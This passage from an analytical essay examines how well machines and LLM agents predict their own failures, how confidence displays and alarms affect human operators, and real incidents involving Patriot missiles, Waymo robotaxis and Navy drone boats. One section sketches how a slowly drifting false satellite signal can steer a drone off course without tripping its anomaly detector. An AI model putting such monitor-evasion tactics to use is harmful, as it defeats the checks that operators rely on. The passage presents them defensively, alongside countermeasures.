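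Kaddour and colleagues improved calibration by telling the second agent to look for bugs before estimating. For GPT, this reduced the average calibration error from 42 to 30 points. However, the instruction lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad work. A simple correction based on past results reduced the error to 1 point, but it is useful only when the next task resembles the past ones. Asking several models was not a reliable check either. Before the work began, all three agreed in 87 per cent of cases on whether a task would succeed, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

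Other tests found the same bias. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), which covers long web-research tasks, agents halfway through a task put their chance of success at 77 per cent on average, but only 31 per cent succeeded. Their confidence at the last step was better calibrated but still too high.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before they took any action. The large model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. This pattern should worry users most, because the estimates became less accurate as the models became more likely to fail.

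It is unclear whether newer models do better. GLM-5.2's gap is much smaller than those Kaddour and colleagues found, but the tasks and the method were different. *Blind Spots* compares large models with small ones, not old models with new ones. Training might help more than waiting for better models. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that an agent estimate at every step whether the whole task will eventually succeed, rather than whether the current step is right. This is a sensible target because a long task may have several good next steps, and only the outcome shows whether the agent was on course.

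### When somebody deceives the sensors

An opponent can make a new situation look familiar. Suppose someone sends the drone a false satellite-navigation signal that moves its apparent position by half a metre every second. The drone steers to correct the false drift, so its reported position stays on the planned route and matches the model's predictions. After ten minutes, its true position is 300 metres from the reported one. A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't flag the signal, because it looks like ordinary navigation data. The drone's estimate of how the flight is going is wrong because it relies on the same false position that led the drone off course.

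The best defence is to check the reading against a source that the opponent doesn't control. The drone could compare its satellite position with the movement of the ground in its camera images, or with the accelerations it measures. The opponent then has to falsify both readings consistently, which is harder. But if the false position drifts slowly enough, the discrepancy can stay within the second sensor's normal error, especially if that error grows during the flight.

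Lowering the drone's confidence can be just as effective. If the drone returns home whenever its confidence falls, an opponent can stop a mission with a smoke canister or a bright lamp. A lower confidence threshold makes this harder, but the drone will then also keep flying through more real problems. The tests above covered weather, malfunctions, traffic and difficult tasks, but not an opponent who studies the monitor and adapts to it, so the monitors would probably score lower on a battlefield.

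### Is it better than the operator's own guess?

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. The navigator has to decide whether to fly under the bridge in any case, and without the machine's estimate she has only her own. This is a fair standard, but an average can hide the cases that matter. Imagine that she and the drone each predict the outcome of 100 approaches:

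| | Clear air, 90 approaches | Smoke, 10 approaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions by the drone | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Correct predictions by the navigator | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The drone's predictions are more accurate than the navigator's overall but less accurate in smoke. She would do best to use the drone's predictions in clear air and her own in smoke, which would give 94 correct predictions. To do that, she has to know when the drone's predictions are unreliable. A detector that reliably flagged situations new to the drone would therefore be valuable even if the drone could not predict whether it would succeed.

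There is little evidence on whether operators judge new conditions better than the machine does. Tesla drivers interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) often took over because they expected the car to fail. Because they took over, nobody knows how often they were right. Wang and colleagues found that the takeover predictor built into openpilot, a driver-assistance system, did much worse than a simple model that also used the driver's inputs. This doesn't show that the drivers judged well, because the models were predicting the drivers' own actions.

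GPT-5.2-Codex, a language-model agent, solved about a third of such tasks. A user who knew only that, and predicted a 35 per cent chance of success every time, would have been far better calibrated than the agent. She couldn't have told which tasks would fail, but the agent could barely tell either. A track record can therefore be a better guide than a self-assessment for familiar kinds of work, but new kinds have no record, so the user has to rely on how hard the task looks to her.

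To settle the question, researchers would have to put operators and machines through the same unfamiliar situations, record both predictions beforehand, and let the machine continue under safe conditions to see which was right. They should score new situations separately from familiar ones, because a machine's predictions could be much more accurate overall but less accurate than the operators' in an unfamiliar condition such as smoke.

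## Does telling operators how confident the machine is help them?

A machine's confidence estimate can help only if it changes what the operator does. Suppose the flood drone reports low confidence before it flies to the bridge beside the power line. The navigator may trust the drone less, or she may trust it more because it warned her. She may take the controls or skip the bridge. The crew may come home with more photographs or fewer. Each of these effects can occur without the others. For example, she could take over at the right moment and still hit the cable.

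### How researchers measure the effects

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. To check whether the trust is well calibrated, they can also ask people how accurate the machine is and compare their answers with its actual accuracy.

To measure intervention, researchers can count how often people take over. If they know what the machine would have done, they can also separate needless takeovers from missed ones. A rougher measure is the control proportion:

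(machine's actions − person's actions) / (machine's actions + person's actions)

If the drone makes 30 moves and the navigator makes 10, the control proportion is (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the drone made every move and −1 if the navigator did. It doesn't measure whether she took over in the right places.

Mission success seems easiest to measure, but cancelled missions need a separate count, because a crew that cancels every flight never crashes.

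*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) lists nearly 60 measures under four stages: the robot's assessment, its message, the person's understanding of the message, and the robot's reading of the person's response. These stages help researchers locate a failure. If the navigator flies under a bridge despite a warning and crashes, the estimate may have been too optimistic, the wording may have misled her, or she may have understood the risk and accepted it. Researchers can't distinguish these causes if they record only the crash.

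### Reports before the task

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid. The robot could drive itself, or the person could steer. Debris threw the robot off course, and a crater ended the task. People could see only the area near the robot and places it had already explored. In some tasks, the robot first reported how confident it was of reaching the goal, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

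Participants began each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they cancelled the task, and a tenth of a point for each move they made themselves. Thirty manual moves lost them as many points as cancelling, so they had a reason to let the robot drive when they thought it could.

Teams failed less often when the robot gave an accurate report than when it gave none, but people also cancelled more tasks. The statistical test covered successes, failures and cancellations together, so it doesn't show that more robots reached the goal. Its effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call moderate. The test also treated 904 tasks as separate observations, although the same people did several each, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

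The reports had a clearer effect on who drove. People steered significantly more when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence than when it reported good or very good. Trust barely changed, with ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rising slightly when reports were accurate, but neither increase was significant. How well the robot drove affected ratings much more. People who worked with a robot that drove well rated it about one standard deviation higher than people whose robot chose half its moves at random.

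Part of the benefit may have come from information about the map. The robot's simulations included craters that the person couldn't see yet, so a report of bad confidence also revealed that the route was difficult. A plain message such as "many craters ahead" might have worked just as well.

*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes another online experiment that also used a navigation task and reports comparing the robot's ability with the operator's expectations. The reports improved performance and helped people choose when to rely on the robot. This time trust increased too. The two experiments agree more on behaviour than on trust, which suggests that people can use a report well without changing their general opinion of the robot.

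### Confidence that changes during the task

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the others saw its confidence, updated continually.

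The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the software's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which matters in icing because a stalled tail can require the opposite control movement to a stalled wing. The experiment is good evidence that updating pilots on the software's confidence can improve both their judgement and their flying, since both groups had the same software and the pilots without updates also knew it had faults.

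In automated driving, the person is often doing something else when the car needs help. In *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), 34 drivers did a search task on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway through varying fog. One group also saw an animated heart on the instrument panel, with a number beside it. The heart beat 50 times a minute in clear air and up to 140 in thick fog, and the screen briefly turned red when the rate rose. After a long stretch without trouble, the car failed once and asked the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have collided.

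Drivers who saw the heart display knew more about the situation and took over more safely. They also matched how much they watched the road to the level of uncertainty. But the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with the search task. These are drawbacks if people use an automated car so that they can do other things.

Drivers could also see the fog through the windscreen, so the display was mainly a signal to look up. That is more useful for a distracted driver than for one who is already watching. A drone crew could gain more from such a display because its members can't see the drone's surroundings directly.

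Kunze and colleagues describe two earlier driving studies with similar results. In a study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, drivers who were shown an uncertain-looking face in unclear situations kept a longer time to collision. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show the car's confidence. Drivers who could see the bars looked away from the road for longer, yet took over faster than drivers who couldn't.

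Some operators benefit more than others. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* describes a simulator study in which drivers saw uncertainty displayed separately for different functions of the car. Takeover performance improved most among less experienced drivers, and interviews suggested that extra workload was a major obstacle to larger gains.

### When the confidence shown is wrong

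Some participants in the 2022 grid experiment worked with a robot that chose its confidence reports at random, and they tended to follow the reports anyway. The experiment did not test how much this harmed the missions, but people who take over when reported confidence is low and leave the robot alone when it is high will do both at the wrong times if the reports are wrong.

Sarter and a colleague tested an aid for pilots flying in icing conditions, though the aid did not report its confidence. Accurate information helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than with no aid. The harm was greatest when the display told pilots what to do instead of describing the aircraft's condition, and when the icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who is told only the aircraft's condition still has to choose an action, which may give her a chance to notice that the information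 is wrong.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared good and poor confidence estimates while holding the machine's accuracy constant. Sixteen engineers and scientists, in two rounds of eight, worked with software that correctly labelled 80 per cent of pictures of animals and vehicles. For each of 50 pictures, the software indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to provide the label.

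In one session, the software based its requests on the probability it gave to its own label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. In the other, it used a separate program that had learned to predict when the label was correct. The results from the first round were:

| Average per 50 pictures | Poor confidence estimate | Learned confidence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Person stepped in although the software was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
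| Person let a wrong label through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34 per cent higher with the learned estimate, a difference of nearly two standard deviations. A second round, which used a different method of deciding when to ask, gave similar results. Ingram and colleagues had earlier found that showing an image classifier's confidence did not increase trust in it. Warmsley and colleagues suspect that this was because the confidence was unreliable.

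This is the clearest evidence that the quality of the estimate matters, but each round had only eight people, all of whom worked with AI. The pictures were sharp and easy, so a person who stepped in could nearly always give the right answer, which a navigator who takes over in smoke might not be able to do. Participants also saw the software's label after every picture, so they learned quickly whether its requests made sense.

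### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

The BMW monitor's false-positive rate of 20 per cent would swamp a navigator with false warnings when failures are rare, and a much lower rate doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that 1 flood mission in 100 leaves the drone's design limits. The drone flags 90 per cent of those missions, along with 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 missions:

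- 100 leave the design limits, and the drone flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 stay within the limits, and the drone flags 495 of them.

That makes 585 warnings, of which 90 are true, or about 15 per cent. In general, if b is the share of missions that leave the limits, h the share of those that the drone flags and f the share of the rest that it flags, then

share of warnings that are true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

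The result depends much more on false flags and on how common the problem is than on how many real problems the drone catches:

| Missions that leave the limits | Flagged among those | Flagged among the rest | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 2.5% | 27% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 2% |

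A warning that is true 15 per cent of the time is still useful. It means the mission is 15 times as likely as usual to leave the limits, and if no warning comes, the chance falls to about 1 in 940. Whether the navigator should act on a warning depends on how much time or money the action would take. If ignoring a true warning means losing a $20,000 drone, she loses about $3,000 on average for each warning she ignores. Spending two minutes to check the camera picture is clearly worthwhile, but cancelling every flagged mission might cost more than it saves.

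The operator learns how reliable the warnings are by seeing them one at a time. The drone flags about 1 mission in 17, and there is a 43 per cent chance that her first five warnings will all be false. If they are, she may well have decided by then to ignore the warnings.

### What false alarms do to operators

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance (the cry-wolf effect), and missed events tend to reduce reliance. Designers usually set alarms to go off easily because a missed event seems worse than a false alarm. This protects reliance but reduces compliance.

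*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments on this trade-off, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small display showed other aircraft. An alarm warned of aircraft that would come within three miles, and it was right about 75 per cent of the time. Misses and false alarms were equally common in one experiment, while in the other there were four false alarms for every miss.

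More false alarms made pilots about a second slower to respond in some conditions, which fits the cry-wolf effect. But these pilots were far better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, and their tracking error was about 11 per cent lower. They probably tracked better because they could leave the traffic display alone when the alarm was silent. The researchers couldn't fully explain the large gain in accuracy, although slower responses gave the pilots more time to see where the other aircraft was going.

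So a moderate number of false alarms may be worth accepting. But about 70 per cent of the alarms in that experiment were true, compared with 15 per cent in the flood example. Roughly half of the aircraft were real conflicts, much more than any pilot would meet in normal flying. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to alarms for very rare events, where the cry-wolf effect may be much stronger. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

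### A number, a word, a reason or a request

A number gives the most detail but takes the most interpretation. A navigator who sees confidence fall from 82 to 74 per cent has to decide whether the change matters, and may have to do so many times on one flight. A word such as "bad" is quicker to read but doesn't show what counts as bad. Both formats have helped people in experiments, but none of the studies above compared them directly on the same task.

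Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary alarm with one that had an extra level for uncertain cases, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic" instead of "conflict". The extra level brought no general benefit. In the experiment with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, it increased tracking error by about 7 per cent, and it sped up responses when the tracking was easy but slowed them down when it was hard. Earlier studies had found some benefits from graded alarms, so the evidence is mixed, but a busy operator may not have the attention to spare to tell an uncertain alarm from a definite one.

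Giving a reason for low confidence can tell the operator where to look. "Low confidence: camera contrast falling" directs the navigator to the picture, while "low confidence" alone leaves her to search. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025; a different Kunze from the one behind the heartbeat display) gave 60 people in an online simulation an alert about the car's uncertainty before the request to take over. Participants understood the reason for the request better and felt more prepared. These results are mostly self-ratings, which are weaker evidence than driving performance. Participants also needed time to read the situation. Switching from a very distracting task remained hard, and the early alert helped only modestly.

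A request for help requires the least interpretation because the machine has already compared its confidence with a threshold, and the operator only has to decide whether to respond. But somebody has to set the threshold, and the method for setting it can go wrong. In the first round of the picture experiment, the software initially asked for help when its confidence was below 50 per cent. It lowered this threshold by five points each time the person declined a request and raised it by five each time the person stepped in unasked.

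Lowering the threshold when people decline requests for help works if they decline because they don't think the software needs it. If the navigator declines three requests because she is busy with another drone, the threshold falls to 35 per cent, and the drone then doesn't ask for help when its confidence is 40 per cent. A machine that adapts to its operator needs a way to tell whether she disagreed or was busy, and a fixed level of confidence below which it always asks.

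### When to tell the operator, and how often

A report before take-off takes up little of the navigator's attention, since she can read it before the mission gets busy. Updates during the flight keep the report current, but she has to notice them. Kunze's doctoral thesis on uncertainty displays points out that people busy with another task are likely to miss changes on a display they have to look at directly.

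Designers have tried showing the machine's confidence where people are already looking. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes a simulator study in which 215 drivers watched videos while a head-up display showed the car's changing uncertainty. Seeing Machines' *Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving* says the researchers compared three designs by where drivers looked and how easy the designs were to use. For a drone crew, the equivalent would be putting the warning beside the camera picture instead of on a separate screen.

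Reporting the machine's confidence after a task can teach the operator how reliable that confidence is, though it comes too late to help with that mission. In the picture experiment, the software's label and confidence score appeared together after the decision. A navigator could learn the same way from a list of past flights that shows the drone's prediction beside the outcome.

Confidence reports take up much more of an operator's time when she supervises several machines. If the navigator has to check each drone's confidence for two seconds every half-minute, one drone takes up 7 per cent of her time and six take up 40 per cent. Warnings take less time than constant checks, but they also become more frequent as drones are added. With the figures from the flood example and ten drones in the air, at least one drone would raise a warning in about 45 per cent of joint missions if their problems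 were unrelated. Often the problems will be related. Smoke drifting along the river, for example, could make six drones raise warnings in the same minute, when the navigator can properly help only one. The drones would then need to rank their warnings by urgency, and the rest would have to hover or turn back without her help.

One machine's errors can also affect how much people trust the others. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. Three drones were always right. For some participants, the fourth was right only 70 per cent of the time. Those who didn't know this tended to trust all four drones about equally, so the unreliable drone lowered their trust in the reliable ones.

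Other participants learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every decision. Their trust matched each drone's reliability better, but they did not perform clearly better. They also benefited from the experimenters knowing every drone's exact reliability, an advantage real crews rarely have. Attaching each warning to a particular drone and task would probably help a navigator with ten drones avoid doubting the whole group because of a fault in one camera.

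### Do the benefits extend to true surprises?

These experiments mostly tested ordinary variation in difficulty. The grid robot reported low confidence because its model already contained the craters. The beating heart always matched the fog because the experimenters linked it directly to visibility. The picture software was shown kinds of animals and vehicles that it had been built to recognise. Each experiment therefore tested whether people could use good information from the machine, and they generally could.

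The machine may have nothing useful to report when something truly unexpected happens. If the drone misses the smoke and its confidence stays high, a navigator who has learned that the display is usually right may notice the smoke later than one who has no display. In Helldin's study, drivers who could see the car's confidence looked away from the road for longer, which is a benefit while the display is right but could be dangerous when it is wrong. Sarter's icing experiment comes closest to a direct test, and its results were worst when wrong information coincided with an unfamiliar condition.

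Updates during the task help when the machine can at least detect that something has changed. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* includes a demonstration in which a supervisor used such updates to decide when to take control, but this can't show how much the updates help. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people worked with a real robot that gave such updates while they did other tasks, which tests attention more realistically.

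A better test of surprise would give some crews a confidence display and others none, let both fly enough ordinary missions to form habits, and then introduce a hazard that the machine can't recognise. The researchers should record how long each crew takes to notice it. They should also include a hazard that the machine does detect, since a display could help a crew with one kind of hazard but slow its response to the other.

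## What happened when real operations met the unexpected?

Experimenters choose their surprises in advance and can stop when something goes wrong, whereas surprises in real operations are unplanned, and investigators often disagree about the cause. The same questions still apply to each case: what surprised whom, whether anyone had practised for something similar, whether the machine gave a warning, what people did, and what changed afterwards.

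### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies whatever the radar tracks, and the system identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. According to a British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004), the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

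*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a detailed account of the crews' part in this. Hawley is an Army psychologist whose work with the system goes back more than 35 years. He explains that the Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through every step.

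After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire. The F-18 was lost under this new arrangement:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare.
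3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, and found the F-18.

The false track was a fault, but the launch was an automation surprise in which the launcher worked as designed. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The precaution that commanders took after the first accident also meant that an ordinary order could now cause a launch.

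Training had made such errors more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that operators had learned to trust the system's software, and Hawley adds that crews qualified by performing rote drills. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

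The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises long before the war, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had also warned the Army about relying on automatic mode.

The Board's public summary (the full report is classified) mentions no warning from the system that either classification was doubtful. Doubt would have been reasonable, because Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a tiny error rate would then produce a few false targets, for the same reason that most warnings of a rare event are false. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriots' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

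### Who was to blame, and what changed

Each investigation suggests a different remedy. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. The British account also mentioned that the identification equipment had failed, but added that the crew were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise the aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the shootdowns to flawed procurement and software development. The Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

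In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters, who could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the evidence looked clear only in hindsight. The case is a good example of what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded immediately by barring the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so the rule largely removed the Patriots from the war. Luckily, Hawley writes, no more missiles came. The Patriots had performed well against the earlier missiles, with eight of nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable, so tighter human control weakened an effective defence.

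The Army's later changes were more moderate. It added oversight to decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reported in 2017 that crews in operational tests still made errors of this kind, particularly when events did not go as planned. This fits the experiments with pilots, in which practice with one kind of failure carried over poorly to others. Hawley is not neutral, since the accidents confirmed his own warnings, but he could see how little had changed.

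### Robotaxis in a dark city

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat intersections without working lights as four-way stops and, in uncertain cases, to request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this approach had worked in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

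Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Some lights failed as early as noon, but this caused the cars no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at the intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

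Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo warns that the count includes stops for traffic jams and other ordinary reasons. SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

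SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold in one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

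Unlike the Patriot, the cars did request help when they were uncertain. Each request may have been sensible given what that car could detect, but the number of requests surprised the people who ran the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, although the software also contributed, because its designers had decided when a car should request help and that it should wait for an answer.

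Stopping when in doubt is usually the safe thing for a car to do, and rules for automated driving rely on that. But the blackout showed that while other vehicles can drive around one stopped car, dozens of stopped cars can block fire engines on their way to the original fire.

### How many people have to stand by?

As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer specific questions, and the car can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. One person can serve about 43 cars this way, as long as the cars need help at different times.

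Waymo has not disclosed how many assistants were working on the night of the blackout. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, also refused to say how often their cars request help. Outsiders therefore can't reconstruct the actual queue of requests that night, but invented figures can show how such a queue forms.

Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each answer takes half a minute. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If they are constantly busy, the average wait is

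wait = N/R − d − s

where N is the number of cars, R is the number of requests answered per minute, d is how many minutes a car drives between requests, and s is the time an answer takes. At 40 answers a minute, the assistants need 20 minutes to serve all 800 cars once. If each car drives for 10 of those minutes and spends half a minute getting its answer, it waits for the other 9.5.

| | Driving time between requests | Assistants | Average wait | Cars stopped for help at any moment |
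|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60 minutes | 20 | Almost none | About 7 |
| Blackout | 10 minutes | 20 | 9.5 minutes | About 400 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 10 minutes | 40 | Under a minute | Fewer than 60 |
| Blackout, half as many requests | 20 minutes | 20 | Under a minute | Fewer than 60 |

The cars can request help almost three times as often as usual before a serious queue forms, but beyond that point waits grow quickly. This might be why Waymo's first five hours were quiet. It also means a company can't judge its spare capacity by how well it coped with a small outage.

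The example is simpler than a real city. Waymo's assistants serve many places, so more of them could have switched to helping cars in San Francisco, and the cars crossed some dark intersections without asking for help. But the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. A poor connection can delay an answer even when enough assistants are available. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

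Extra staff would have little to do for most of the year, so Waymo has concentrated on reducing its cars' requests for help. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and its head of product told San Francisco's supervisors that cars there "don't even need to reach out" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dark lights also triggers an internal alert, which could cut much of the hour that passed before Waymo suspended its service.

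This fix is sensible for another blackout, but police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during this one, and a car that treats every dark light in the outage area as a four-way stop would follow the wrong rule there. The cars therefore still need to detect when one intersection differs from the rest. The fix also does not cover an earthquake or a flood, which could raise a different question for hundreds of cars at once.

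A prompt answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all assured the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An assistant who joins partway through a situation lacks context, like the navigator after forty quiet minutes, and has less time to catch up when the queue is long.

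### What California changed

California's motor vehicle department issued new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, most of which it had been preparing since 2024. Since July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. Remote assistants must be trained for their tasks and able to immobilise a car. The department can now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours; before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

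The 30-second limit addresses the 53-minute call, but it applies to calls from emergency services, not requests from the cars. The company could meet it by adding a few telephone staff while its cars still waited for responses. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, saw the blackout as a reason to regulate how companies use remote help.

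Companies must now also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, including whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. Previously, the department learned of such events from social media and the news. But a car counts as stuck only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96 per cent of the blackout stops ended with the car driving on, so they would not count, however long the car had blocked the road. A rule based on how long a car stood still would reveal much more about overloaded remote assistance.

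### Drone boats off California

During a US Navy trial off California on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Jeans reported this for Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter. The captain survived. DefenseScoop reports that the Navy stopped the test early and urgently asked the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for help with the rescue.

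In July, an uncrewed boat stalled during another test, and a second uncrewed boat ran into it while officials tried to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video in which the moving boat hits a wave, rides over the stalled boat's foredeck and appears to continue on its course.

The towing accident somewhat resembles the loss of the F-18. A person towing a boat presumably expects it to follow passively, just as the officer expected a launcher on "ready" to wait for another order. In both cases, people were wrong about whether the machine could act by itself. A large light showing that the engine is live might do more to prevent this than a confidence estimate, because the estimate may be very high even when the machine's action surprises people.

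The collision is harder to interpret because the stalled boat's fault was visible, but the video doesn't show whether the moving boat failed to detect it or failed to receive a warning about it. GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025) summarises the Reuters report as blaming both incidents on human error and software faults, including lost communication between onboard and external software. The summary garbles other details, so this is weak evidence. If it is correct, testing each program separately would not have been enough.

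Surprises like these are a reason to hold trials, because a stalled boat is a much smaller problem in a test area than in a battle, and engineers can examine it afterwards. But the tow put a person close to a machine whose behaviour was still uncertain. A better test plan would have required disconnecting the towed boat's engine or keeping people out of its reach, in case the boat started by itself.

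### What incidents can and cannot show

These cases revealed problems that the experiments were unlikely to find. The experiments usually paired one crew with one machine, so they could not show what happens when hundreds of machines ask for help at once. Their participants were also all members of the team, while much of the harm in the real cases fell on people outside the team, such as aircrews returning to base and an ambulance crew stuck behind a robotaxi. Waymo says it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. That training is useful for moving a single car, but it doesn't help a dispatcher who can't reach the company.

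Cases are much weaker evidence about remedies. A Patriot crew trained to question the computer might have spared the F-18, or might have had too little time to do so. The change to the launchers after the Tornado was shot down was a reasonable precaution, but it was part of the sequence that led to the second accident. Nobody can rerun either night with a different crew, and a later period without accidents doesn't prove that the changes worked. After the F-18 was shot down, for example, the Patriots stopped firing altogether.

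Simulators could partly solve this problem. Instructors could recreate the false ballistic missile for crews with different kinds of training, without telling them which incident it was, and count how many stop the launch. They should also simulate genuine missile attacks, because otherwise a crew that always refuses to fire would score perfectly. Waymo could replay the blackout with different numbers of assistants and different rules for when a car should request help. These tests would simplify what happened, but they would allow a direct comparison of remedies.

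Incidents are also a biased sample. Surprises that people handle well seldom lead to an investigation, so the record contains too few examples of training or self-assessment that worked. The 7,000 dark intersections became public because Waymo was defending itself. Most of the automation surprises in the survey of airline pilots would have gone unrecorded if nobody had asked about them. Hawley mentions stories of near misses with Patriots in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army still came to rely more on automatic mode.

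California's new rules may make this worse in one respect. Companies no longer have to report every time a test driver takes over for safety. They must report hard braking on faster roads and takeovers that follow a system failure. A driver who takes over before anything has failed may therefore leave no record, even though trainers could learn from how well the driver handled the surprise.

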